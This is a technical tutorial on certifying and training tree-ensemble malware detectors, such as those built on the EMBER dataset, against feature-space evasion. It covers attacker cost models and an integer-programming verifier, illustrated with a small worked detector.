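# Robustness verification and robust training of tree ensembles for malware detection

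## How tree-based malware detectors decide, and what a robustness certificate says

A tree ensemble is a classifier that combines the outputs of many decision trees. Antivirus products and spam filters use such ensembles to screen files, messages and links. Software first extracts a fixed set of numerical features from each item. For a program, these might include its size, the number of system functions it imports and how random its bytes look. The ensemble turns these features into a single score and classifies the item as malicious if the score is high enough.

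Malware authors have an incentive to look for small changes that lower the score while the program keeps working. Robustness verification tries to prove that, for a given file and a stated limit on what the attacker may alter, no permitted change to the features flips the verdict. Robust training builds the trees so that more of these proofs succeed. Both deal with the list of features rather than the file itself, so how useful a proof is in practice depends on how well the stated limit matches what attackers can do to a file.

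In a Windows product the ensemble is likely to be one layer among several. Vendors keep the details secret, but *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes the layout that outsiders infer. Signature matching comes first and takes hundredths of a second. Next, a static model, such as a tree ensemble, examines the file without running it, which takes fractions of a second. Files with inconclusive scores go on to a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs each file for several seconds and records what it does. An attacker can avoid the sandbox by getting a file's static score below the lower cut-off, because the file then passes as benign.

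### Trees, forests and boosting

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature of the input with a fixed number, called the split threshold. Inputs at or below the threshold go left, and the rest go right. Every path ends at a leaf, which holds the tree's output. In a malware detector, that output is often a number, positive for evidence that the input is malware and negative for evidence that it is benign.

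A single tree is a crude classifier, so practitioners combine many. A random forest grows its trees independently, each on a random resample of the training data, and averages their outputs or takes a vote. Boosting grows trees one after another, and each new tree corrects what the sum of the earlier ones still gets wrong. If the current ensemble gives a malicious training file a probability of 0.7, the next tree has a shortfall of 0.3 to make up on that file. The ensemble adds a fraction of the new tree's output to its sum, and the next round starts. LightGBM and XGBoost are widely used software libraries for this. (The full name is gradient boosting, because the shortfall is a slope of the training loss with respect to the score. An attacker would want the slope of the score with respect to the features, which is a different quantity.)

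For a boosted ensemble of m trees, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, write the prediction in two steps. The leaf values that an input x reaches add up to a raw score,

score(x) = t₁(x) + t₂(x) + … + tₘ(x),

and an increasing function, the link, converts that sum (into a probability, for instance) before the comparison with the decision threshold. Since the link is increasing, a verifier can ignore it. Some threshold on the raw sum gives exactly the same verdicts, and subtracting a constant turns the comparison into a test against zero.

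An attacker's choice of which trees to target is also harder with a boosted sum than with a majority vote. Every tree counts equally in a vote, so the attacker picks the trees that are easiest to flip. In a boosted sum, the attacker must also consider how much each leaf changes the score, since a leaf that is easy to reach may barely change it, while one that is harder to reach may change it a lot.

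The example detector is a small, made-up model that keeps the arithmetic simple. It uses two features, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Feature *a* is the file's entropy, a measure of how random its bytes look, and feature *b* is its import count. The detector adds the outputs of three trees to get a score and flags the file if the score is above 0.

| Tree | Condition | Leaf value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ≤ 0.45 | −1.0 |
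| 1 | a > 0.45 | +0.8 |
| 2 | a ≤ 0.55 | +0.8 |
| 2 | a > 0.55 | −1.0 |
| 3 | b ≤ 0.45 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0.45 < b ≤ 0.60 | +0.3 |
| 3 | b > 0.60 | −0.4 |

Trees 1 and 2 have one node each. Tree 3 has two nodes. Its root compares *b* with 0.45, and the right child compares *b* with 0.60. A file with a = 0.50 and b = 0.40 scores 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.1, and the detector flags it. Together, trees 1 and 2 isolate the entropy band from 0.45 to 0.55, which neither could do with a single comparison.

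### EMBER, the reference detector

Real tree-based detectors read thousands of features. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) introduced the dataset that researchers still use as a common reference. It covers 1.1 million Windows programs but contains only their features, which avoids copyright problems with benign software and the risk of distributing live malware. The training set has 900,000 files, a third malicious, a third benign and a third unlabeled. The 200,000 test files are newer, so detectors are tested on software they could not have seen in training. A file was labeled malicious if more than 40 antivirus vendors flagged it and benign if none did. Anderson and Roth call the dataset relatively "easy", since this rule leaves out the disputed cases.

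EMBER describes each file by eight groups of features. Five require software that can parse the Windows executable format:

- general information, such as file size, the number of imported functions and the presence of a signature
- header fields, such as the timestamp, the target machine and the linker version
- the names of imported libraries and functions
- the names of exported functions
- the size, entropy and other properties of each section of the file

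The remaining groups can be computed for any file. One counts how often each of the 256 byte values occurs, one is a joint histogram of byte values and local entropy, and one summarises the printable text, including counts of web addresses and registry keys.

The names of imported libraries and functions are hard to represent in a list of fixed length. EMBER's code uses feature hashing, in which a hash function assigns each name to one of a fixed number of slots, and different names may share a slot. Imported libraries get 256 slots and individual functions get 1,024, so imports fill more than half of the final list of 2,351 numbers. If a threat model lets an attacker change every feature a little, more than half of those changes are therefore to hashed imports.

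The baseline detector is a LightGBM model with default settings of 100 trees with 31 leaves each. A link function converts the raw sum of the trees' outputs to a score between 0 and 1. LightGBM's usual link for two classes is the logistic function, under which a score of 0.871 corresponds to a raw sum of about 1.91. With the decision threshold at 0.871, the model detects just under 93% of the malware in the test set and wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of the benign files. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, detection rises above 98.2%. Anderson and Roth also trained MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, on the same files. It detected 92.2% and 97.3% of the malware at the two false-alarm rates, after ten days of training on two graphics cards. The LightGBM model took three hours to train on a laptop, plus 20 hours to turn the raw features into vectors.

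The method has changed little since. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, collected 3.2 million files in six formats from September 2023 to December 2024 and extended the feature list to 2,568, adding code-signing details and 88 indicators of problems parsing the file. The benchmark model is still LightGBM, now with 500 boosting rounds and 64 leaves per tree. After training on 52 weeks of files, it detected 94.48% of the malware from the following 12 weeks at a 1% false-alarm rate. That is below the 2018 figure, but this time a file was labelled malicious if only five unrelated antivirus products flagged it, so the new test set probably includes harder cases.

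Joyce and colleagues also assembled a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal had flagged at first. The trees' area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, drops from 0.997 on the ordinary test set to 0.57 on a mixture of challenge files and benign ones. Some of the drop occurs because malware is rare in the mixture, but Joyce and colleagues conclude that malware detection is far from solved.

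Security teams so far have little reason to replace tree-based detectors with other kinds. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) trained 30 detectors on the same EMBER files and scored them on accuracy, stability over time, resistance to attack and speed. Boosted trees ranked first overall and on every measure except speed, though they still needed less than a second per file on an ordinary processor. Ponte and colleagues attribute this result to the domain knowledge in the features. Once the features have been extracted, training takes four minutes, which helps vendors who have to ship updates constantly. However, the overall margin was small (0.86 against 0.85 for a small network that reads only the first 100 kilobytes or so of a file), and all the training files date from 2017 or earlier.

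Tree-based detectors can also work with far fewer features. In *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) cut the 2,381 features of EMBER's second version to 384. Using pairs of LightGBM models, they still detected 97.50% of malware at a 1% false alarm rate and 91.25% at 0.1%. They judge such compact detectors fit to run on a user's own machine, but warn that the features of obfuscated files can be quite unlike the training data.

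Language models are the newest alternative to tree-based detectors. Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026), in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, cite an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, given decompiled code, classified 80.1% of programs correctly, while XGBoost managed 98.5%. In their own work, they trained a classifier on a language model's internal representation of a textual summary of each file and its decompiled code. Using the model CLM-8B, it ranked malicious files above benign ones with an area under the curve of 0.9943, slightly above the 0.9901 of a classifier trained on the plain facts in the summary. Hand-made features may therefore not keep their lead. However, the system they finally propose still feeds the language model's outputs to gradient-boosted trees, which produce the score.

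### Evasion, distance and certificates

A detection rate is measured on existing files, so it is a poor guide to how a detector will perform once an attacker edits files to evade it. Ponte and colleagues partly address this in EXE-Bench with a genetic algorithm that rewrites file headers or injects pieces of benign programs, using up to 500 queries to the detector per file. A detector that withstands these attacks might still fail against a cleverer or longer one.

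An evasion is a change to a correctly flagged input, within the attacker's allowed set, that makes the detector pass it as benign. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turn the search for the best one into an optimisation problem. For an input x, a classifier c and a measure of distance d:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to c(x′) ≠ c(x).

The smallest value of d is the minimal evasion distance of x. The distance d must account for every difficulty the attacker faces, and it is usually one of four norms. Suppose the attacker moves the example file from (0.50, 0.40) to (0.40, 0.60).

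- L0 counts the features that change, here 2.
- L1 adds up the changes: 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30.
- L2 is the straight-line distance, √(0.01 + 0.04), or about 0.22.
- L-infinity is the largest single change, 0.20.

An L0 limit lets an attacker change a few features by any amount, while an L-infinity limit lets the attacker change every feature slightly, because it measures only the largest change. As Kantchelian and colleagues point out, L-infinity is trivial for yes-or-no features, since the distance is 1 whether the attacker flips one feature or all of them. A cost model, which sets limits and costs for changing each feature, can describe a real malware author more closely than any of the four norms.

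Moving to (0.40, 0.60) gives a score of −1.0 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.1, so the detector still narrowly flags the file. There are infinitely many other moves to check.

A robustness certificate is a proof that no input in the allowed set around x changes the verdict. Calzavara and colleagues define the underlying property in terms of the attacker. Let A(x) be the set of inputs that the attacker can produce from x, including x itself, and let y be the true label of x. The classifier g is robust on x if g(z) = y for every z in A(x). For an attacker with budget k in some norm, A(x) is the set of all inputs within distance k of x. Because A(x) includes x, a detector that misclassifies x is not robust on x, even if it gives the same wrong verdict for every input in A(x).

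A certificate covers only one input, one model and one allowed set of feature vectors. The set may well contain vectors that no working program could have. For example, EMBER's byte frequencies add up to one, so no real edit changes just one of them. Such vectors can make a proof fail even when no working program would evade the detector, but they do not make a successful proof wrong. The certificate offers no protection against a real manipulation that falls outside the set.

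An exact verifier computes an input's minimal evasion distance, while a bounding verifier computes a lower bound on that distance, usually much faster. The bounding verifier certifies every budget below its bound, but for larger budgets it may return "unknown" even when the input is safe. Attacks give an upper bound, since the minimal distance can be no larger than the distance of any evasion they find.

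An attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested boosted trees that tell handwritten 2s from 6s, using L-infinity distance on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The attack found evasions at an average distance of 0.152, nearly three times the true average minimum of 0.057, which the exact verifier took 23 seconds per image to compute. The bounding verifier guaranteed an average of 0.046 in about 0.6 seconds per image.

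Researchers usually summarize results over a whole test set as certified accuracy, the share of inputs that the detector classifies correctly and the verifier certifies for a stated allowed set. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 970 files in a hypothetical test set of 1,000. A bounding verifier certifies 600 of these, an attack succeeds on 250, and the other 120 remain unknown. Certified accuracy is 60%, and the true share of robust files is between 60% and 72%. Only a better verifier or a better attack can narrow that range.

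### Why gradients fail and boxes make proof possible

The standard way to attack a neural network is to compute the slope of its score with respect to every input feature, then change the features in the direction that lowers the score. As Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues note in their account of Windows detectors, this method requires a differentiable detector, and a tree ensemble is not one. Its score changes only in steps. Raising the entropy of the example file from 0.50 to 0.51, or to 0.54, leaves the score at exactly 2.1. Just past 0.55, the score drops by 1.8 because tree 2 switches from +0.8 to −1.0. The slope is zero everywhere except at the split thresholds, where it does not exist, so it gives the attacker no direction to follow. The steps also cause problems for verification. Most standard tools for proving things about neural networks replace each smooth or bent activation function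 with a simpler convex shape around it, and Chen and colleagues explain that these tools do not carry over directly to step functions.

The flat slope of a tree ensemble does not protect it from evasion. Kantchelian and colleagues computed true minimal distances on a digit-recognition task and found that tree ensembles were the most brittle models in the comparison, which included a deep neural network. The flat slope only hides nearby evasions from searches that follow the slope, and genetic algorithms such as those in EXE-Bench don't need one.

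For proof, the staircase is an advantage, because it has finitely many steps. Each leaf has a leaf box, the set of feature vectors that reach it. Every node on the way to the leaf compares a single feature with a single number, so the conditions along the path boil down to one interval per feature. Chen and colleagues compute the boxes in one pass from the root, which starts with an unlimited interval (−∞, ∞) for every feature. At a node with split threshold η on some feature, the left child lowers the upper end of that feature's interval to η if it was higher, and the right child raises the lower end to η if it was lower. All other intervals stay as they were. (Trees whose nodes combine several features would produce slanted regions instead, but ensembles seldom use them.)

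The example detector's boxes can be drawn on a square, with *a* running from left to right and *b* from bottom to top. Tree 1 splits the square with a vertical line at 0.45 into a left box with value −1.0 and a right box with value +0.8. Tree 2 splits it with a vertical line at 0.55 into a left box with value +0.8 and a right box with value −1.0. Tree 3 splits it with horizontal lines at 0.45 and 0.60 into three boxes with values +0.5, +0.3 and −0.4, from bottom to top. Together, the lines divide the square into nine rectangles, and the score is constant within each. The example file is in the middle column of the bottom row, where the score is 2.1.

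Checking whether any of the infinitely many points in the allowed set evades detection therefore reduces to checking whether the set touches a rectangle with a score of 0 or less. Chen and colleagues state this in terms of tuples, where a tuple is one leaf chosen from each tree. A tuple is valid if some point lies in all of its boxes and in the allowed set. The example detector has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 tuples, but three of them require *a* to be both at most 0.45 and above 0.55, which leaves the nine rectangles.

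The distance from a file to a box is just as easy to compute. For each feature, the required change is zero if the value already lies in the box's interval, and otherwise the gap to the nearer end. The chosen norm then combines these changes into one number. The intervals exclude their lower end, so in a file with a = 0.50, a has to increase by slightly more than 0.05 to count as above 0.55. Calzavara and colleagues therefore add the smallest step the computer's number format allows.

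Checking nine rectangles by hand is quick, but each additional tree multiplies the number of tuples by its number of leaves. An ensemble the size of EMBER's first baseline has up to 31¹⁰⁰ tuples, so a practical verifier has to rule out nearly all of them without listing them.

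## Writing down what the attacker can change and at what cost

A verifier takes the allowed set A(x) as an input, so an analyst first has to turn general knowledge about attackers, such as "adding imports is easy", into limits on particular feature values. If the limits are too tight, the certificates don't cover some real attacks. If they are too loose, the verifier finds evasions that no attacker could carry out, so fewer files get a certificate.

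### Why one radius does not fit security data

The simplest allowed set is a norm ball, which contains every vector within a fixed distance of x. An L-infinity ball suits images, where every feature is the colour of a pixel and a small radius keeps the change invisible. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that it does not suit tables of unlike features, and propose measuring what a change costs the attacker instead. Their example is a fraud detector that reads a transaction's amount and the device that sent it. "Imperceptible" has no clear meaning for a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone, and a fraudster would gladly raise the amount from $200 to $2,000, however noticeable the change, if the detector let it through.

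Those costs depend on the feature and on the direction of the change, but a single radius treats all changes alike. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, by Yizheng Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), gives several examples. (The verification results in the previous section came from a different Chen.) It is easy to remove a signature from a malicious program but hard to add one from Microsoft. Inserting unneeded libraries into the import list is easier than removing libraries that the program uses. Spammers pay less for a new domain name than for a new hosting server.

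Chen and colleagues also give a small example, with four data points and two features, in which assuming the wrong shape leads to a worse detector. The best split against a square L-infinity region classifies three points correctly and appears to keep all three correct under attack. But the realistic region is a rectangle, because feature 1 is easier to raise than to lower and feature 2 is hard to change in either direction. Under that attack, only two points stay correct. A split chosen for the rectangle classifies all four correctly, with or without an attack. The example is constructed, so it shows only that the wrong shape can lead to a worse detector.

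A radius also has no clear meaning until the scale of each feature is fixed. If an analyst converts file sizes from bytes to megabytes, a tree's split thresholds shrink by the same factor and every verdict stays the same, but the distances between files change. The sample record that Anderson and Roth print for EMBER describes a file of 33,334 bytes with 41 imported functions and a code section with an entropy of 6.37 bits per byte. With an L-infinity radius of 1 on these raw values, the attacker could add one byte, one import and one bit per byte of entropy, which has a maximum of 8.

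Dividing each feature by its largest value in the dataset removes the units but makes the radius depend on outliers. Joyce and colleagues left files above 100 megabytes out of EMBER2024. If the largest remaining file is close to that limit, a radius of 0.01 lets the attacker add about a megabyte. With a 10-megabyte limit, the same radius would allow a tenth as much. On a logarithmic scale, the radius limits the ratio by which a feature can change. With base-10 logarithms, a radius of 0.3 lets the attacker roughly double or halve the size of any file.

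If the analyst divides feature j by a factor sⱼ, a radius of ε allows a change of sⱼ × ε in the original units. The scale factors therefore act as a cost model, even if nobody chose them for that purpose. *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (2022) scales EMBER's feature groups to similar ranges so that no group dominates the models. This is a sensible reason to scale training data, but it is unrelated to what attackers can change. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021), which uses EMBER among its data, explicitly sets a separate perturbation size for each feature. But no choice of scale factors can make a feature easier to raise than to lower.

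### Boxes with separate limits up and down

Chen and colleagues replace the radius with what they call a cost-driven constraint. For each feature, it maps the current value to the interval of values that the attacker can reach. In the simplest version, feature j may move anywhere in

[xⱼ − lⱼ, xⱼ + hⱼ],

where lⱼ is the limit on decreases and hⱼ the limit on increases. Together the intervals form a box around x. This is convenient for a verifier, because leaves have boxes too, and two boxes overlap exactly when their intervals overlap on every feature.

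The example file has entropy *a* = 0.50 and import count *b* = 0.40. Suppose the attacker can set *a* to any value but can only raise *b*, by at most 0.10. The allowed set is then *a* from 0 to 1 and *b* from 0.40 to 0.50. The splits on *a* at 0.45 and 0.55 divide its range into three pieces, and the split on *b* at 0.45 divides its range into two, so there are six rectangles to check. Trees 1 and 2 add up to 1.6 in the middle piece of *a*'s range and −0.2 in the outer two. Tree 3 contributes at least +0.3, since *b* stays below 0.60. The lowest possible score is −0.2 + 0.3 = +0.1. This is above 0, so the file is certified even though the attacker can choose any value of *a*.

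This result can't be expressed with an L-infinity ball. A ball that allows *a* to take any value needs a radius of 0.50, which would also allow *b* to rise to 0.90. With *b* at 0.90, the score falls to −0.6 once *a* leaves its middle band.

To choose the limits, Chen and colleagues suggest that the analyst consider five cost factors:

- Economic cost: the attacker may have to buy something, such as a domain name or a server.
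- Functionality: a website that secretly mines cryptocurrency has to call the mining function, so removing the call ends the income.
- Suspiciousness: an account that sends more tweets than 99% of users is easy to catch by other means.
- Monotonicity: one direction may be much harder than the other, as with imports.
- Attack seed: an attacker who starts from a benign file and makes it malicious faces different costs from one who disguises existing malware.

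The analyst then rates the cost of changing each feature in each direction as negligible, low, medium or high. These four levels have widths α > β > γ > μ, each a share of the feature's maximum value. In one setting that Chen and colleagues tried on Twitter spam, the widths are 8%, 4%, 2% and 0%, so high-cost changes are impossible. The levels express only relative cost, and Chen and colleagues tune the widths for the best balance of accuracy and robustness. This is reasonable for training, but it doesn't show how far spammers can change a feature, so a certificate needs a separate argument that the box is wide enough.

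That argument does not require exact costs. Kireev and colleagues point out that a lower bound is enough, because a system that withstands an attacker with lower costs also withstands one with higher costs. For a box, this means that each interval must be at least as wide as the range of changes the attacker can actually make.

The intervals can also depend on the file. In one of Chen and colleagues' illustrations, a feature is harder to change near 0 and 1 than in between, so a value of 0.7 can move anywhere from 0.45 to 0.90. In another, the interval depends on the file's class and score. Benign files cannot change. Malicious files that score above 0.9 can only increase the feature, up to 1, and other malicious files can change it by 10% of its value either way. These conditions don't make verification harder, because the original file's class and score are fixed before the search starts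 and the allowed set is still a box. During training, a file's score changes as the ensemble grows, so its interval may change too.

### Prices, budgets and rules

A box lets the attacker use every interval in full at the same time. With thousands of features, this describes an attacker with enormous resources. The alternative is to charge for each change and limit the total. Chen and colleagues use a weighted, directional cost:

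cost(x, x′) = Σⱼ (wⱼ⁺ × increase in feature j + wⱼ⁻ × decrease in feature j).

They set the weights inversely proportional to the box widths. Widths of 8%, 4%, 2% and 0% give weights of 1, 2, 4 and infinity, so one unit of change in a medium-cost feature counts as much as four units in a negligible-cost one.

With a total budget of B, the attacker can raise feature j by at most B/wⱼ⁺ and lower it by at most B/wⱼ⁻. Every change within the budget therefore lies inside the box with those limits, so a certificate for the box also covers the budgeted attacker. However, a file may be safe from the budgeted attacker and still have no certificate for the box, because moving d features to the edge of the box takes a budget of d × B.

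The right budget may differ between inputs. Kireev and colleagues subtract the attacker's cost from the gain of a successful attack and assume that attackers proceed only if the difference reaches some margin. If the gain is the same for every disguise of an input, the budget is the gain minus the margin, so a $2,000 fraud needs a certificate for a larger budget than a $200 one. In their experiments, defences that treated all inputs as equally important could be less robust against attackers who valued some attacks more than others.

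*TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019), a method for training robust trees, describes the attacker by a set of rewriting rules and a budget K. Each rule specifies the feature it changes, a range that the feature's current value must lie in, an interval of amounts that the attacker may add, and a cost. The attacker can apply rules in any order and any number of times, as long as the total cost is at most K. The allowed set contains every vector that the attacker can produce from x this way, including x itself, which has zero cost.

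One of their rule sets concerns census records. A divorced person can claim never to have married at a cost of 1. Lowering the stated education by one level costs 20, raising capital gains by up to $2,000 costs 50, and raising weekly working hours by up to four costs 100. With a budget of 60, an attacker can lower education by three levels, or raise capital gains and make a few of the lowest-cost changes, but cannot change working hours. The scenario and its costs are invented, but the format makes the trade-offs explicit.

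Two rules are enough for the example detector. Each application of the first rule lets the attacker change *a* by any amount at a cost of 1, and each application of the second lets the attacker raise *b* by up to 0.10 at a cost of 5.

| Budget | What the attacker can do to (0.50, 0.40) | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Change *a* freely, or raise *b* to 0.50, but not both | +0.3 |
| 6 | Change *a* freely and raise *b* to 0.50 | +0.1 |
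| 11 | Change *a* freely and raise *b* to 0.60 | +0.1 |
| 16 | Change *a* freely and raise *b* to 0.70 | −0.6 |

A budget of 6 gives exactly the box from the earlier certificate. At a budget of 11, *b* stops at the split threshold of 0.60, which still counts as the left branch, but at 16 the detector fails.

Chen and colleagues state that their constraint is as expressive as TREANT's rules. It handles categories and one-sided limits well, since an analyst can write a separate interval for each case. But the attacker with a budget of 5 has to choose between two moves, and no list of separate intervals can express that choice, because the smallest box that contains both moves also allows them together. Chen and colleagues leave total budgets for each type of cost to future work.

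Rules also have limitations. Calzavara and colleagues say that rules cover or approximate the usual norms. An L0 limit is easy to write: each rule allows any change to one feature and uses 1 unit of the budget K, so K is the number of features the attacker can change. An L-infinity ball is harder to write, because a budget large enough to move every feature once is also large enough to move the feature that uses the least budget several times, which takes it outside the ball. A rule's condition also looks only at the feature that the rule changes, so it cannot refer to the file's score or to a second feature. Working out what the rules allow generally means trying combinations of them, whereas an interval can be read off directly.

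| Description | What it can express | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Norm ball | One limit for all features | Differences in price and direction |
| Box | Separate limits for each feature and direction | Trade-offs between features |
| Conditional box | Limits that vary with the value, class or score | Trade-offs between features |
| Weighted directional cost | Prices per unit and a shared budget | One-off charges that do not depend on the amount |
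| Rules and budget | Fixed-price steps, categories and a shared budget | Separate limits on all features at once, and conditions on the score |

### Features that move together

All of these descriptions treat features as if they could change independently, but one edit to a file often changes many features at once. In EMBER's byte histogram, for example, 3,818 of the sample file's 33,334 bytes have the value 0. If an attacker appends 3,704 zero bytes, the share of zeros rises from about 11.5% to 20.3%, the share of every other byte value falls by a tenth, and the file size increases. A box that lets each of the 256 shares rise by 0.09 includes vectors whose shares add up to about 24 instead of 1.

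Feature vectors that no real file could produce can prevent a safe file from being certified, but they cannot make a certificate wrong. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026), a study of Android malware detectors, likewise treats attacks on feature vectors as a theoretical upper bound, since an arbitrary vector may not correspond to a working app.

A certificate covers an edit only if the box contains every feature change the edit causes. If an analyst lets the import count rise but freezes the file size, real edits will fall outside the box. Herzog and colleagues deal with the same problem when they transplant pieces of benign apps into malicious ones, because each piece brings side-effect features along with the ones the attacker wanted. Version 3 of EMBER's features, which Joyce and colleagues introduced, has many features that change together. It includes the ratio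 of each section's size to the size of the whole file, so appending data lowers the ratio for every section. It also includes the gap between the date of the newest signing certificate and the compilation timestamp, so editing the timestamp changes two features.

When features are hashed, an attacker who only adds imports can sometimes lower a feature's value. Anderson and Roth use scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, to hash imported functions into 1,024 slots. By default, scikit-learn's *FeatureHasher* also gives each name a sign, so some names add 1 to their slot and others subtract 1. An added name can therefore cancel an incriminating one that shares its slot and has the opposite sign. With this setting, a box for an attacker who adds up to k functions has to let each slot change by k in either direction. The box includes changes the attacker can't make, because it lets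 all 1,024 slots change by k at once, while the sizes of the actual changes add up to at most k.

Categories cause a similar problem. Software usually stores a category as a one-hot group, a set of yes-or-no features of which exactly one is "yes", but a box can allow inputs where several or none are. *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (2020) gives an example from text, where a feature for a two-word phrase implies the features for both words. It warns that a search without such background knowledge can combine tree paths that are logically compatible but impossible in the data, and so produce extremely large outputs. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) describes a verifier that accepts one-out-of-k constraints, and integer programs can include many such links between features directly.

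The links between features also restrict attackers. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) describes a tool that modifies Windows programs to give their features chosen values. Most EMBER features are hashed and many of the others depend on each other, so the tool could set only 17. Another tool might set more, but this one was far from able to change all of the more than 2,000 features freely.

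### A cost table for EMBER

Setting thousands of intervals by hand is impractical. For large feature sets, Chen and colleagues suggest grouping features by meaning and writing one constraint for each group, or using a single default radius with exceptions for selected features. They filled in a table of costs for 25 Twitter spam features. The table below shows what a similar one for EMBER might look like, with levels that are rough judgements rather than measurements.

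| Feature group | Cost to lower | Cost to raise | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| File size | Medium | Negligible | Appending data is easy, while shrinking a file means removing or compressing content |
| Byte histogram (256 features) | Low | Low | Appended bytes raise some shares and lower the rest |
| Text strings (104 features) | Medium | Negligible | The attacker can append any text, but the program may need the text it has |
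| Number of imported functions | Medium | Low | The program has to obtain removed functions in another way |
| Hashed imported functions (1,024 slots) | Low | Low | With signed hashing, an added name can move its slot either way |
| Compilation timestamp | Negligible | Negligible | The attacker can overwrite the field |
| Target machine | High | High | A wrong value can stop the program from loading |
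| Presence of a signature | Negligible | High | Removing a signature is easy, while obtaining a trusted one is not |

*Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability* (2020) notes that strings may be simple to change but warns that some header edits leave a file unable to run. The header therefore needs several rows, since fields such as the timestamp and the target machine have little in common beyond their location.

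Percentage widths can also fail for yes-or-no features. If the feature is 1 for a signed file, a "negligible" width of 8% lets it fall only to 0.92, so a tree that splits at 0.5 still sends the file down the signed branch. To let the attacker remove the signature, the width has to be 1, whatever the value of α.

A certificate does not cover edits that take the file outside the described set. In the worked example, *a* was free and *b* could rise by 0.10. Suppose the attacker packs the program, which means compressing or encrypting its contents, and the file moves to a = 0.95 and b = 0.05. The score is 0.3, so the detector still flags the file, but the certificate did not guarantee this because it did not allow for a fall in *b*. If the attacker instead adds enough imports to reach b = 0.61 and moves *a* to 0.60, the score is −0.6 and the file passes as benign. This does not contradict the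 proof, because *b* rose by more than 0.10. Herzog and colleagues limit their attacker to additions, a common choice because removing components may break the malware. They acknowledge that removal and obfuscation are feasible and fall outside their threat model. On Windows, attackers also pack programs and rename sections, so a box built around additions alone leaves out known methods of evasion.

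## Finding the cheapest evasion exactly with integer programming

Kantchelian and colleagues translate the problem into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) to search a real ensemble without listing every combination of leaves. A MILP minimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Given enough time, a general-purpose solver such as Gurobi finds the minimal evasion distance and proves that no closer evasion exists.

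### Why no method is fast on every ensemble

Kantchelian and colleagues show that a fast method for finding evasions would also solve 3-SAT, a classic hard problem. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "x₀ or not x₁ or x₂", each with three true-or-false variables, any of which may be negated. The task is to decide whether some choice of values for the variables makes every clause true.

The proof converts each clause into a small tree. In an example with 13 clauses, the detector has one feature per variable, and a value above 0.5 means "true". Each tree checks its clause's three variables one after another, and only one path makes the clause false. For the clause above, it is the path where x₀ is false, x₁ is true and x₂ is false. The leaf at the end of that path has the value −13, and the tree's other three leaves have the value +1.

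If all 13 clauses are true, the score is +13. If one is false, its tree contributes −13 and the other 12 trees add at most +12, so the score is at most −1. An input with a positive score therefore exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. Reversing the sign of every leaf gives the same result for inputs that score as benign.

Checking a proposed input is quick, taking only one pass through the trees. This makes the problem NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the ensemble. Finding the nearest evasion is at least as hard, because it also settles whether one exists.

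The difficulty comes from combining many trees over many features. Chen and colleagues show that verifying a single tree takes only linear time, because the verifier can measure the distance to each leaf box with the wrong classification and keep the smallest. They also show that verifying an ensemble takes polynomial time if the number of features is fixed, but that number is the exponent, so the result does not help with EMBER's 2,351 features. The trees in the 3-SAT proof are artificial, however, and Kantchelian and colleagues point out that trained ensembles may be easier in practice.

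### Describing the trees with constraints

The program needs one yes-or-no variable for each distinct split in the ensemble. The example detector has four:

- p₁ = 1 if a ≤ 0.45, and 0 otherwise
- p₂ = 1 if a ≤ 0.55, and 0 otherwise
- q₁ = 1 if b ≤ 0.45, and 0 otherwise
- q₂ = 1 if b ≤ 0.60, and 0 otherwise

Trees that compare the same feature with the same threshold share a variable. Some combinations of variable values are impossible, since a feature value that is at most 0.45 is also at most 0.55. The constraints p₁ ≤ p₂ and q₁ ≤ q₂ rule out these combinations. A feature with K split thresholds needs K − 1 such constraints, which leave K + 1 possible patterns, one for each interval the thresholds create.

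Each leaf also has a variable, which is 1 if the input reaches the leaf and 0 otherwise. Numbering the seven leaves in the order of the detector's table, the constraints are:

- Tree 1: ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ = 1 and ℓ₁ = p₁
- Tree 2: ℓ₃ + ℓ₄ = 1 and ℓ₃ = p₂
- Tree 3: ℓ₅ + ℓ₆ + ℓ₇ = 1, ℓ₅ = q₁ and ℓ₆ ≤ q₂ ≤ 1 − ℓ₇

The sum constraints ensure that the input reaches exactly one leaf per tree. The other constraints make the leaves consistent with the splits. Every input passes through the root, so the root's split variable equals the sum of the leaf variables on its left. If an input doesn't reach a lower node, all the leaf variables below that node are 0. So for lower nodes, the constraints only prevent the input from reaching a left leaf if the node's condition is false, or a right leaf if it is true.

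The last constraint requires an evasion, which for this detector means a score of 0 or less:

−1.0ℓ₁ + 0.8ℓ₂ + 0.8ℓ₃ − 1.0ℓ₄ + 0.5ℓ₅ + 0.3ℓ₆ − 0.4ℓ₇ ≤ 0.

For EMBER's baseline, the right-hand side would be about 1.91, the raw sum at its decision threshold.

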